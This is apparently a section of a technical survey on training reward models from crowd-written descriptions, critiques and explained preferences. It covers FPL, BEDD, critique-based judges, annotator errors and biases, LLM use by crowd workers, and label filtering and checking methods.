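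Hirota and colleagues predict comments by assuming that users tend to ask for changes that lead towards their ideal trajectory. They also assume a weighted-sum reward when choosing queries, but train a neural network on the resulting comments. In simulation, the method learned people's average preferences faster with chosen queries than with random ones. In a study with ten people, choosing the queries raised subjective scores by 8.31% on average compared with random ones. The gain is modest and the sample is small, but users don't have to write any more than they would with random queries.

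### Preferences along named axes

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, annotators still watch two trajectories, but they judge them separately on several axes, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. With the robot and the fragile objects, they can prefer one trajectory for speed and the other for safety. The method, FPL, applies the Bradley-Terry model to each axis. If $\tau_k^+$ is the better trajectory on the axis with text $l_k$ and $\tau_k^-$ is the worse one, the loss for a pair is

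$$-\sum_{k}\ln\sigma\big(r(\tau_k^+ \mid l_k) - r(\tau_k^- \mid l_k)\big)$$

Training leaves out any axis on which the annotator called the trajectories equal.

On the real robot, the reward model is a vision-language model that receives camera images and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" The same model scores every axis. If one annotator writes "speed" and another writes "fast", the model's pre-training should help it treat the two alike. With a separate reward model for each axis, someone would have to merge the synonyms first.

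The researchers then score every recorded trajectory on a set of axes and train the robot's policy to imitate the recorded actions, including the scores in its text input. When the robot is in use, a person requests high scores, and the policy produces the kind of behaviour that had such scores in training. The researchers can then record new trajectories, collect more preferences and repeat the process.

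FPL's four real-robot tasks were setting a table, moving toast to a plate, folding shorts and putting a cube into one of three bowls. For the toast task, annotators wrote their own axes. They compared 295 pairs using 41 different labels, and the researchers obtained 1,477 separate judgements from these comparisons. The appendix lists predefined axes for the other three tasks, but another passage describes annotators naming their own for the shorts. The paper doesn't give the number of annotators.

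The table shows success rates, with 20 attempts per task and method.

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Also imitate the robot's successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
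| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The cube task disadvantages the overall preference, because the robot has to use a different bowl on request and one score can't represent three goals. Excluding this task, FPL still averaged 73%, compared with about 40% for the best alternatives. But in a simulated task with two objects to put away, FPL succeeded 84% of the time and the overall preference 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

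Collecting a label took about 1.85 times as long for overall preferences as for FPL, because FPL annotators answer several questions about each pair they watch. With five axes, annotating a pair for FPL therefore takes about $5/1.85 \approx 2.7$ times as long as making a single overall choice. FPL still did better than the overall preferences in the "more pairs" row, with less annotation time. For that row, the researchers collected about as many overall preferences as FPL had axis judgements, except for the shorts, where they collected fewer but still used more annotation time than FPL.

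These results show the value of separate judgements more clearly than the value of words. In simulation, FPL worked well with a reward model that had one output per axis and received no text. In one test, the demonstrations included fast placements of a nut on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. FPL learned to place the nut quickly on the right peg, in 253 steps, while learning from overall preferences took about 392.

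The main benefit of writing the axes in words is that annotators can add criteria nobody planned. While the robot was learning to fold shorts, annotators first judged whether each fold happened at all. Once it folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and final alignment.

### Reasons from a fixed list

Annotators can also give reasons without writing anything. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of trajectories in which a simulated off-road robot drove around obstacles to a goal. People picked the better trajectory and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". They answered 350 queries in total.

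The neural network has a shared first layer and two outputs. One output is the reward, which Nayak and colleagues train with the Bradley-Terry model. The other predicts the reasons that the person ticked for the preferred trajectory. The reasons affect the reward only through the shared layer, which has to represent whatever helps to predict them. In FPL, by contrast, the axis determines which scores the model compares. Nayak and colleagues' network predicts reasons from the preferred trajectory alone, although "shorter path" makes sense only in relation to the other trajectory.

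The policies were trained on the driving task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. The experiments also tested a penalty on large rewards and sudden changes in reward, which needs no extra labels. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision, and how often three annotators preferred the resulting behaviour in blind comparisons. The two figures in each cell are for weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

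| Reward model trained on | Success | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 67%, 65% | 33%, 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73%, 68% | 65%, 67% |
| Choices with penalty | 75%, 82% | 68%, 82% |
| Choices and reasons with penalty | 78%, 73% | 67%, 80% |

Reasons helped a lot when there was no penalty, but the penalty alone helped at least as much. With the penalty in place, adding reasons made the robot keep farther from obstacles at both weights but did not make annotators like its behaviour more. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the network from fitting the 350 choices too closely, and the study gives only weak evidence that they add information the penalty can't replace. Ticking a box to give a reason takes little time, though Nayak and colleagues don't report how much.

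### Written justifications for Minecraft videos

A much larger set of explained comparisons comes from BASALT, a competition in the video game Minecraft. The competition uses tasks that are hard to express as a reward function, such as building a house that matches the rest of a village or making a waterfall and photographing it. *BEDD*, by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, published 3,049 comparisons between videos of 17 players: 13 programs from the 2022 competition, two simple baseline programs and two human experts.

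Sixty-five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged the comparisons. They spent 273 hours in total, or about 5.4 minutes on each comparison. They decided which player did better, explained why in their own words and answered specific questions, such as which player seemed more human-like. The explanations contain 114,070 words, about 37 per comparison. If workers typed 20 to 40 words a minute, the writing took one to two minutes per comparison.

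Milani and colleagues count the words in these justifications and classify their sentiment, but don't train a reward on them. No other method in this section uses the justifications. Their sentiment alone would make a poor reward, because a judge who explains why one player was better tends to praise that player, even if both did badly. In the comparisons that Milani and colleagues analysed by player, 63% of justifications were positive for a program that acted at random, and 66% for one of the two best competition entries.

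A reward model would therefore need to use the content of the justifications. It would also have to improve on the workers' answers to the fixed questions, which already provide about nine judgements per comparison. For example, the answers show that the top program made waterfalls about as often as people did but put them in worse places. The text is worth the extra minute or two only if it covers points that the questions don't cover.

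### Human critiques for training a judge

Research on language models tests more directly whether explanations improve a reward model. Some reward models for text are language models that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Developers usually train such a judge by rewarding it for picking the same answer as a person. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a judge with only two options can often pick the right one for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases, and for one small specialised judge the figure was 44%.

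Wang and colleagues therefore add a bonus for critiques that make the same main arguments as a human critique of the same answers. The judge's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if only the choice is right} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the critique also matches} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Another language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and computes an F1 score, which has to exceed 0.5. Suppose the human made two arguments and the judge made three. If one of them matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the judge gets no bonus. If two match, F1 is 0.8 and it gets the bonus. Counting recall alone would encourage the judge to list every argument it can.

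Human critiques are expensive, so only part of the training data had them. Wang and colleagues trained a second model on those examples to predict the reward and used its predictions to set the bonus for the rest. They kept updating this model during training because the judge's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than using no critiques. A project with explanations for only some of its comparisons could have the same problem.

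Wang and colleagues report that a judge with 7 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 64.8% on seven benchmarks with the bonus, compared with 61.6% when trained on choices alone. But the seven accuracies they list for the judge with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain seems to be 1.9 percentage points rather than 3.2. Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, which supports the claim that the critiques contain information that the choices lack. Wang and colleagues used critiques from an existing dataset and compared judges trained on the same examples, not on equal amounts of annotation time. Annotators might have produced more plain choices in the same time, and the experiment doesn't show whether those would have improved the judge more than the critiques did.

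## Errors and biases in crowd-written descriptions

All of these methods depend on people accurately describing the behaviour they watched. Crowd workers sometimes make mistakes, and the harm depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether they are random across clips. Random mistakes mostly weaken the learned reward. But if many workers make the same mistake about the same kind of clip, the reward model learns the mistake, and an agent can then earn the most reward for the wrong behaviour.

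### Five kinds of mistake

The crudest mistakes come from inattention. When Goyal and colleagues collected sentences for LEARN, some workers gave answers such as "Good game!" and "Well played". The researchers discarded a worker's whole set of six sentences if it contained such an answer or if all six were very similar. Workers wrote three descriptions for each of the 2,708 clips, so they must have submitted 1,354 sets. The sentences missing from the final data amount to 209 sets, or about 15%. The researchers did not compare the sentences with the clips, so they would not have noticed a worker who typed six varied sentences without watching.

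Bad spelling and grammar often do less harm than one might expect. Goyal and colleagues kept sentences such as "ladder dwon and running this away", and one of their commands for climbing down a ladder was "move on spider and down on the lader". For that command, LEARN's score had a correlation of 0.10 with how often the agent moved down and a clearly negative correlation with every other common move. The correctly spelled "climb down the ladder" gave almost the same pattern, so the word "down" was apparently enough. A typo in that word could do more harm, because an encoder that learns each word separately cannot connect "dwon" with "down". LOReL's pre-trained encoder splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, so it may recover part of the meaning.

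A description can be true but so vague that a positive pair containing it teaches the model little. "Wait" fits any clip in which the player stands still, and "pressing down the object", from PixL2R, fits several tasks.

Misperception is harder to spot because the description looks fine on its own. For one PixL2R task, Goyal and colleagues received both "Push toaster handle down" and "Push down the red block". For another, they received "Push peg in to hole" and "Push the green button", so at least one worker had probably misidentified the object.

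Directions can also be ambiguous. For the same task, one worker wrote "Rotate the lever anticlockwise" and another wrote "Turn the faucet to the right". Both may have described the same movement accurately, even though a turn to the right is usually clockwise. If a handle turns anticlockwise as seen from above, the part nearest the viewer moves to the right. Cen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a person facing the camera moves to his left and therefore towards the right of the picture. They found that both people and captioning models make mistakes with such details.

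The last kind of mistake is describing a failed attempt as a success. In LOReL's cleaned data, "insert the plug into the socket" appears 46 times and "reach the socket" 48 times. A plug resting against a socket looks much like an inserted one, so some of the 46 insertion descriptions may be of failed attempts. The instructions from Nair and colleagues also listed the insertion phrase as an example, which made it easy to choose. LEARN's workers had no rule about failed attempts. One of them wrote "jump to collected gold coin and little move", which is false if the player missed the coin.

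### Mistakes that fall at random

Let $p$ be the probability that a sentence really fits a clip, given the information the model receives. Suppose a share $a$ of true matches enter the training data as non-matches, and a share $b$ of true non-matches enter it as matches. (The false negatives from random pairing count towards $a$.) A classifier that fits these labels perfectly then outputs

$$(1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)\,p$$

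instead of $p$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.06$, this is $0.06 + 0.74p$. A sentence that certainly fits gets a score of 0.80, one that certainly doesn't gets 0.06, and one with an even chance gets 0.43.

The scores are wrong, but their order is still right as long as $a + b$ is below 1, because a higher $p$ then always leads to a higher output. At $a + b = 1$, every clip gets the same score, and above 1 the order reverses. Labels chosen by tossing a coin have $a = b = 0.5$, so workers would have to do worse than guessing to reverse the order.

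A planner like LOReL's only needs the order, so these errors would not change its choices. Potential-based shaping is also largely unaffected. LEARN's potential is $\phi = 2p - 1$ if the model outputs $p$, and the errors turn it into $0.74\phi - 0.14$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the added reward $F$ becomes

$$0.74\,F + 0.14\,(1-\gamma) = 0.74\,F + 0.0014$$

The agent gets about three-quarters of the guidance, plus a tiny constant.

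A fixed threshold is more vulnerable to random errors. A system that rewards the agent only when the score exceeds 0.9 will never do so unless someone adjusts the threshold for the noisy model, because even a perfect match scores 0.80. Random errors also reduce the difference in score between matches and non-matches from 1 to 0.74, so researchers need roughly $1/0.74^2 \approx 1.8$ times as many labels to detect it equally well.

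### Mistakes that depend on the clip

The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every clip. This is reasonable for typos and for workers who don't watch the clips, but much less so for misperceptions and credited attempts, because these happen when a clip is hard to interpret.

Suppose the command is "pick up the marker". In half of the successful grasps, the marker is in plain view and workers always describe the grasp correctly. In the other half, the gripper hides the marker, and 40% of workers write something else, such as "reach the marker". The average $a$ is still 0.2. Suppose also that failed grasps make up 6% of the clips that don't fit the command, and that 70% of workers describe them as successes. If workers wrongly describe about 2% of the other non-fitting clips as fitting the command, the average $b$ is still 0.06.

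| Clip | True answer | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Successful grasp, marker in view | 1 | 1.00 |
| Failed grasp | 0 | 0.70 |
| Successful grasp, marker hidden | 1 | 0.60 |
| Other clips | 0 | 0.02 |

The average error rates are the same as before, but a failed grasp now scores higher than a successful one with the marker hidden, so the planner will favour failed grasps when the gripper blocks the view. More descriptions from the same kind of worker would not help, because they would only bring the model's scores closer to 0.70 and 0.60. An estimate of the overall error rate would not reveal the problem either.

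### LEARN's test with added noise

In task 8, Goyal and colleagues added random noise to LEARN's potential, with a mean of zero and standard deviations from 0.01 to 1.0. Since the potential lies between −1 and 1, the strongest noise was about as large as the signal. Language still helped when the noise was substantial, so they conclude that LEARN's predictions are fairly robust.

This conclusion holds only for random noise. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise at step $t$, the added reward is

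$$\gamma(\phi_t+\varepsilon_t)-(\phi_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{t-1})$$

The noise is zero on average, so it doesn't change the average reward for each kind of step. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a single reward is off by about $1.4\sigma$, but the average over $n$ independent visits to the same situation is off by only $1.4\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.014 for $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 visits. Shaping also removes most of the noise within an episode, because each $\varepsilon_t$ raises one reward and lowers the next by the same discounted amount.

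A bias the model learned from its annotators does not average out in this way. If the model overrates the first jump in a room by 0.3, the agent gets nearly the same false encouragement every time it jumps there, and the average error over 10,000 visits is still about 0.3. Even then, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the bias mainly slows LEARN's agents down, but LOReL's robot has no other reward to correct it.

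The test also covered only one task, and the noise was added after LEARN had been trained, so the test doesn't show how well the model would cope with more mistakes in its training descriptions.

### One word for several actions

Task 14 is more informative about shared biases because it is the only task in which language significantly slowed learning. The table shows how LEARN's score correlated with the frequency of each move while the agent was training.

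| Command | Down | Jump | Left | Right | Jump-left | Jump-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump once then down" | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.51 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| "go down the rope and to the bottom" | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| "jump once and climb down the stick" | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

For the first command, the score rose about as much with moves left as with moves down, although the command doesn't mention moving left. The plain jump hardly mattered. This fits Goyal and colleagues' explanation that people use the same word for jumping straight up, left or right.

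This can happen even when workers make no mistakes. "Jump" correctly describes all three moves, and someone watching the game can see which one is meant. But LEARN's model receives only the counts of joystick moves and has to learn from these what the word refers to. If most clips described with "jump" show sideways jumps, it will link the word to those.

The word "jump" can't explain the whole failure, though. The second command doesn't contain it, and its score still rose more with moves to the left and right than with moves down. Players may often have to move sideways to reach a rope, so clips described with the word "rope" would contain a lot of sideways movement. The instructions may also have contributed, because one of the two examples shown to workers was "Jump once while going left", and workers who copied it would have strengthened the link between "jump once" and left. But there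 is little evidence for this, since the third command also begins with "jump once" and its correlation with left is weak.

### What people leave out

The workers who described PixL2R's videos mostly named the object that the robot handled and ignored everything else on the table. Researchers call such systematic omissions reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain that people normally try to give listeners as much information as they need and no more. Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog usually writes "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would suggest that the position matters. People also rarely mention what is absent from a scene or what will obviously happen next, such as a ball in the air coming down.

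Kamath and colleagues tested how much this depends on the instructions by having workers on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, describe the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing image datasets. The COCO instructions ask for none of the four kinds of information in the table, and the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions ask for the number and position of objects. The researchers wrote the fourth set to ask for all four kinds.

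| Captions that mention | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | All four kinds requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Before or after | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

People can write about what is absent or what happens next, but they rarely do so unless asked. Asking for one kind of information does little to make people include the others. Requiring longer captions did not fix these omissions, because people mainly added more of the kinds of detail they already tended to mention.

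Video descriptions have a similar gap. Cen and colleagues had their best annotators rate captions from older datasets on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 can mean that a caption doesn't mention an aspect. MSR-VTT, a 2016 collection of short clips with captions by crowd workers, scored 3.3 for motion, 1.2 for the scene and 1.0 for spatial layout. ActivityNet Captions scored 3.7, 1.5 and 1.3. This is partly good news for reward learning, because a relatedness model most needs to learn about actions.

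Asking for more detail may fill gaps in a description, but it also gives the writer more chances to make mistakes. MSR-VTT's captions have about ten words and contain few invented details. ActivityNet's have about 50, and Cen and colleagues found more false statements in them, especially about subjects and their positions.

### Manner, side effects and safety

Kamath and colleagues' explanation suggests that people would also leave out how carefully someone does something and what they avoid, although the study didn't count words for either. LOReL's data fit this. The 25 most common sentences cover 1,128 of the 3,200 annotations, and none mentions speed, force or anything the robot knocked over. But 395 of the 1,128 include "left" or "right", always to specify a drawer. The desk has two drawers, so workers gave the position when they needed it to identify the object. Manner isn't always missing,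 since one of LEARN's 20 printed descriptions begins "going slow".

Suppose a robot opens a drawer gently in one clip and yanks it open in another, knocking over a cup. Workers describe both clips as "open the drawer". Both descriptions are correct, so both clips are positive examples, and a reward model that fits them perfectly gives them the same score. An agent trained with that model gets no extra reward for opening the drawer gently, and it may learn to yank if yanking opens the drawer more reliably or a few steps sooner.

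Because of such omissions, PixL2R could reuse sentences across scenes, but they can't teach a model what the arm should stay away from.

A user could add the missing condition to the command, such as "open the drawer without touching the cup". This helps only if the model has learned what "without" means, and negation is one of the things people leave out of captions. Kamath and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For each photograph, the models chose among four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]". Three of the four attributes applied to the object, so only one caption was true.

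The versions trained on ordinary English captions chose correctly 11.5% to 13.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they largely ignored "not" and tended to choose captions that named attributes the object had. Given the description "the arm does not touch the cup", a reward model with this weakness might give a higher score when the arm touches the cup. The reward models that Huang and colleagues tested failed in a similar way when an instruction began with "do not".

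More data of the same kind is unlikely to fix this. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of CLIP that differed in size and in the amount of training data. The larger ones did only slightly better on negation and no better on spatial relations. Generative models did better, but the best one tested, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly only 64.7% of the time. It dates from 2024, and current models may be better.

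### Whose words the model learns

LEARN, PixL2R and LOReL don't mention the workers' age, country or first language in their accounts of data collection. The wording of the descriptions gives only hints. For example, "Just jump and little move to right side" may come from someone whose first language isn't English, or from someone in a hurry.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Participants on both platforms were mostly white, with about as many men as women, and those on Mechanical Turk were younger. But the survey was limited to people in the United States with an approval rate above 98%, so the sample is weak evidence about crowd workers elsewhere.

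A worker's background can affect which words they use and what they describe. PixL2R's workers wrote "faucet", so a British user who asks the robot to "turn on the tap" may be using a word outside the model's 248-word vocabulary. According to a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, which Kamath and colleagues cite, people from different cultures describe different features of the same image even when they have the same instructions.

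Recruiting workers from more countries could therefore add variety, but some gaps would probably remain. Kamath and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It did slightly better on negation than the same model trained only on English captions (15.5% against 11.5%), but worse on the other three skills. Its negation score was still below chance. They conclude that speakers of all these languages leave out the same kinds of information. But the evidence comes from a single model, and translation may have removed some differences between the languages.

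A worker's writing habits can also appear in both the training and test data. Each LEARN worker described six clips from one game, which could include both training rooms and test rooms, so a worker who always called a rope a "stick" could do so in both sets. PixL2R held out sentences but doesn't report holding out workers, so a person whose sentence is in the test set may have written training sentences for other tasks. In both cases, the test may measure how well the model handles people whose habits it has already learned, and a new user could get worse results. To measure performance on new users, researchers would have to put all of each worker's sentences in either the training set or the test set.

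LOReL's simulated experiments come closest to such a test, because the nine volunteers who reworded the commands had not contributed to the training data. But a program generated the training sentences, so the lower success rate with the volunteers' wordings reflects the difference between template and human wording, not a difference between groups of people.

### Answers written with language models

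The descriptions for LEARN, PixL2R and LOReL were all written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Workers who write descriptions today may use a language model. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so when asked to summarise a text. Xu and Malkin also cite an online survey in which 34% of participants admitted using a language model, and an estimate that AI wrote about 30% of open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys after ChatGPT's release.

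In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about privacy and drones. They recorded copying, pasting and typing, and asked participants at the end whether they had used AI. They flagged anyone who said yes, copied questions and pasted in outside text, or pasted something for every open-ended question. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 3% to 19% and 71% to 91%, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

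The figures are estimates because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a language model. They also counted people who wrote an answer themselves and had a program polish it. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so a small group may have submitted many of the answers. Describing clips also differs from answering a survey, because a worker can paste a survey question into a chatbot in seconds, but giving it a video takes more effort.

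For clip descriptions, the effect depends on how workers use the language model. If they watch the clip, write a sentence and have the model correct it, the model should fix errors such as "dwon" and mostly preserve the meaning. But workers may paste in only the instructions and ask for a plausible answer. For LEARN, this might produce "Climb down the ladder and jump to the right", whatever the clip shows. Such a sentence is as unrelated to the clip as "Good game!", but it is much harder to recognise as unrelated.

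Workers can also upload screenshots, but two frames from a three-second clip don't show what happened in between, so the language model has to guess. Cen and colleagues examined captions that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote from frames two seconds apart. The model often confused left and right, described movements that did not happen and called moving shots static. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and some accept whole videos, but they can't recover movements that the screenshots don't show.

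Language models also change the answers' style. In the survey, flagged answers to one open-ended question had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. LEARN's descriptions average about seven words, so answers like these would contain many more claims about each clip. The flagged answers were also more alike, averaging 0.535 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.347 for the rest. A reward model trained on such answers would learn from a narrower range of wordings than its users are likely to choose.

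Language models don't supply what people leave out, either. Kamath and colleagues found little negation or temporal information in LLaVA-1.5's training data, much of which GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 mentioned positions and numbers when instructed to, but often got them wrong.

The most serious consequence may be that workers stop making independent mistakes. Suppose three people describe each clip, as for LEARN, and each of them independently has an 83.7% chance of using a language model. At least two of the three would then use one for

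$$3 \times 0.837^2 \times 0.163 + 0.837^3 \approx 93\%$$

of clips. At Prolific's rate of 8%, this share would be about 2%. If the workers use the same model or similar ones, they may all submit the same wrong direction for the same clip, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the description is correct.

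## Filtering, checking and combining crowd labels

The simplest way to improve a set of labels is to delete the bad ones. For LEARN, Goyal and colleagues dropped a worker's whole set of six sentences if it looked careless. Carelessness is easier to spot in a set than in a single sentence. "Go left" is a good description of some clips, but six versions of it suggest the worker was careless.

The rule also deletes some good work. A worker who typed "Good game!" for one clip lost five other sentences that may have been fine. A careful worker who happened to get six clips of a figure on a ladder could have lost all six sentences.

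For PixL2R, Goyal and colleagues automatically removed clearly bad descriptions using simple rules, such as ones based on the number of words and characters. Length rules are easy to apply and catch empty or garbled answers, but they miss fluent sentences about the wrong object. At ten seconds each, one person could have checked all 520 descriptions against their videos in about an hour and a half.

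### Dropping idle and unclear clips

Nair and colleagues deleted the idle and unclear episodes from LOReL's data. The table shows how often the real robot completed each command in ten trials, with a reward model trained on the remaining 1,600 episodes and with one trained on all 3,000.

| Command | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 70% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 20% |
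| Move the stapler | 50% | 10% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 0% |
| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 30% |
| Average | 66% | 26% |

Over all 50 trials, the totals are 33 successes against 13, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001, Fisher's exact test). The results for single commands are less certain.

Nair and colleagues think the "do nothing" episodes dominated training. Suppose the training procedure makes each negative pair from a random sentence and a random mismatched clip. Without filtering, 53% of the sentences and 53% of the clips come from the 1,600 useful episodes, so only about 28% of the negative pairs contrast one real task with another. These pairs teach the model how opening a drawer differs from reaching a marker.

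Swapping the images also mislabels idle episodes. The robot is still idle when the episode runs backwards, but LOReL counts the swapped pair as a negative example of "do nothing". The model therefore gets nearly identical images with opposite labels, which may be one reason the network had much more trouble fitting the unfiltered data.

Nair and colleagues expect rare instructions to be affected most, but the marker result doesn't fit that expectation well. Among the 25 most common sentences in the cleaned data, 207 annotations describe reaching a marker, nearly as many as the 241 for opening the left drawer. A better explanation may be that workers often wrote "do nothing" when they were unsure. An arm that stops beside a marker leaves the desk unchanged, so workers could easily have called it idle. Without filtering, such episodes would become negative examples of "reach the marker". Consistent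 with this, the two reaching commands lost the most, 70 and 50 percentage points, while the two drawer commands lost 20 each.

This would also help explain why LOReL's simulated version worked with its idle episodes left in. Those episodes made up a smaller share of the simulated data, but a program had also labelled them, so every "do nothing" label was correct.

### What deletion loses

The filter removed 2,800 of the 6,000 descriptions that Nair and colleagues collected. It also removed many examples of aimless movement. A planner that samples random actions often predicts such movement, and the reward model has to give it a low score. LOReL's data still contain some failures, such as "grasp next to the marker", but only those that a worker recognised and described.

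With two answers per episode, researchers can drop an episode when either worker gives up or only when both do. Suppose each worker independently fails to recognise a real action 20% of the time. The first rule would lose 36% of the useful episodes and the second would lose 4%, but the second would leave more idle episodes in the data. Nair and colleagues' description of their filter fits either rule.

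Researchers could also keep the episodes that both workers called idle and use them only as negatives for other commands. The model would then learn to give aimless movement a low score without learning "do nothing" as a command. If both workers missed the same reach, though, that episode would become a false negative for the reaching command.

### Checking workers against known answers

Researchers can identify unreliable workers by giving them some clips with known answers. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) did this for pairwise preferences in *Uni-RLHF*. They hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, mixed comparisons that experts had already judged into their tasks, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

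The procedure was tested on recordings of a simulated car turning left across traffic. Five annotators each judged 100 trajectories under three conditions: with only a task description, with five expert examples and explanations added, and with the filter added as well. Agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98%. Part of the last increase is a selection effect, since the filter keeps the labels of people who agree with experts.

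A short check can catch guessing. If a worker must answer at least eight of ten comparisons with known answers correctly, someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. Descriptions need a different check because a clip has no single correct description. For example, researchers could include a few clips of failed grasps and reject any description that claims the robot picked something up.

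Yuan and colleagues then trained reward models on the filtered crowd choices. For comparison, they trained others on synthetic choices, which a program made using the task's own reward. The table gives scores for five Atari games and success rates for three driving tasks.

| Task | Task's own reward | Synthetic choices | Crowd choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
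| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Driving, cruise | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Driving, left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Driving, cut-in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

The differences between crowd and synthetic choices in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are smaller than the variation between training runs, of which there were only three. On a larger set of simulated movement and navigation tasks, crowd choices scored 0.4 to 4.1 points lower than synthetic ones with the most stable learning algorithm, on a scale where an expert scores 100. With two other algorithms, crowd choices sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

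The crowd's choices were about as useful overall as those of a program with access to the reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the program is short-sighted, while people judge a clip as a whole. These results come from filtered choices between two clips, so they are weak evidence about unfiltered labels or about sentences.

### Why sentences can't be put to a vote

Majority voting among three workers can settle a choice between two clips, because at least two of them will agree, but it may not settle on a description of one clip, because they may write three different correct sentences.

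Three correct wordings of the same behaviour are better training data for a relatedness model than one, so the aim is to remove the wrong sentences and keep the rest, rather than choose a single best description.

One way to check a crowd-written sentence is to ask another person whether it fits the clip. This turns free text into a yes-or-no question that several people can vote on. Suppose 85% of the sentences are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted sentences reduces the share of wrong ones from 15% to about 4%, but someone has to watch every clip again.

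Rejected sentences can also serve as negative examples. If a checker rejects "pick up the marker" for a failed grasp, the sentence and the grasp form a negative pair that a person has confirmed and in which the right object is in view. Checkers could also review a sample of the randomly generated negatives to estimate how many are false.

Checkers may make the same mistakes as writers, however. If the gripper hides the marker from the writer, the checker can't see it either. A specific question, such as "Did the marker leave the desk?", may help by drawing attention to the relevant detail, but only if the video shows it.

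A cheaper approach is to compare the sentences with each other and flag any that are unlike the rest. A simple measure of similarity is the number of words two sentences share divided by the total number of distinct words in the two. "Climb down the ladder" and "go down the ladder" share three of five distinct words, so they score 0.6, while the first sentence and "go left" share none and score 0.

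This measure fails on some of the sentences that PixL2R's workers wrote. "Open the door" and "Close the door" score 0.5 although they contradict each other. "Rotate the lever anticlockwise" and "Turn the faucet to the right" score only 0.125, although both may describe the same movement. A pre-trained sentence encoder should match more synonyms, but it may also score opposites as similar, because people use them in similar contexts.

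### Agreement among language models

For critiques, a program also has to interpret the text, and it can misinterpret even a sensible comment. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave the comments from their grid experiment to five language models and compared the cells that each model labelled as good or bad. Of the labels that all five models produced, 84% were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one model produced.

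They suggest keeping only the labels on which most models agree. In their data, at least three models agreed on 73.3% of the labels from guided comments, but on only 48.5% of those from unguided ones. The rule would discard about a quarter of the guided labels and half of the unguided ones. They didn't train an agent on the remaining labels, so they haven't tested whether this filtering helps.

Checking whether the models agree can reveal a misread comment, but not a mistake by the person who wrote it. If someone clearly praises the wrong cell, all five models should label that cell as good.

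Once comments have been turned into labelled cells, researchers could also combine different people's labels by voting, but most labels would have no second vote because people mostly comment on different things. The overlap that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report implies that two people who produce equally many labels share about 19% of them without guidance and 37% with it.

### Estimating how reliable each worker is

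When several workers answer the same yes-or-no questions, their pattern of agreement shows how reliable each one is, even if nobody knows the right answers. The Dawid-Skene model from 1979 is the best-known method based on this idea.

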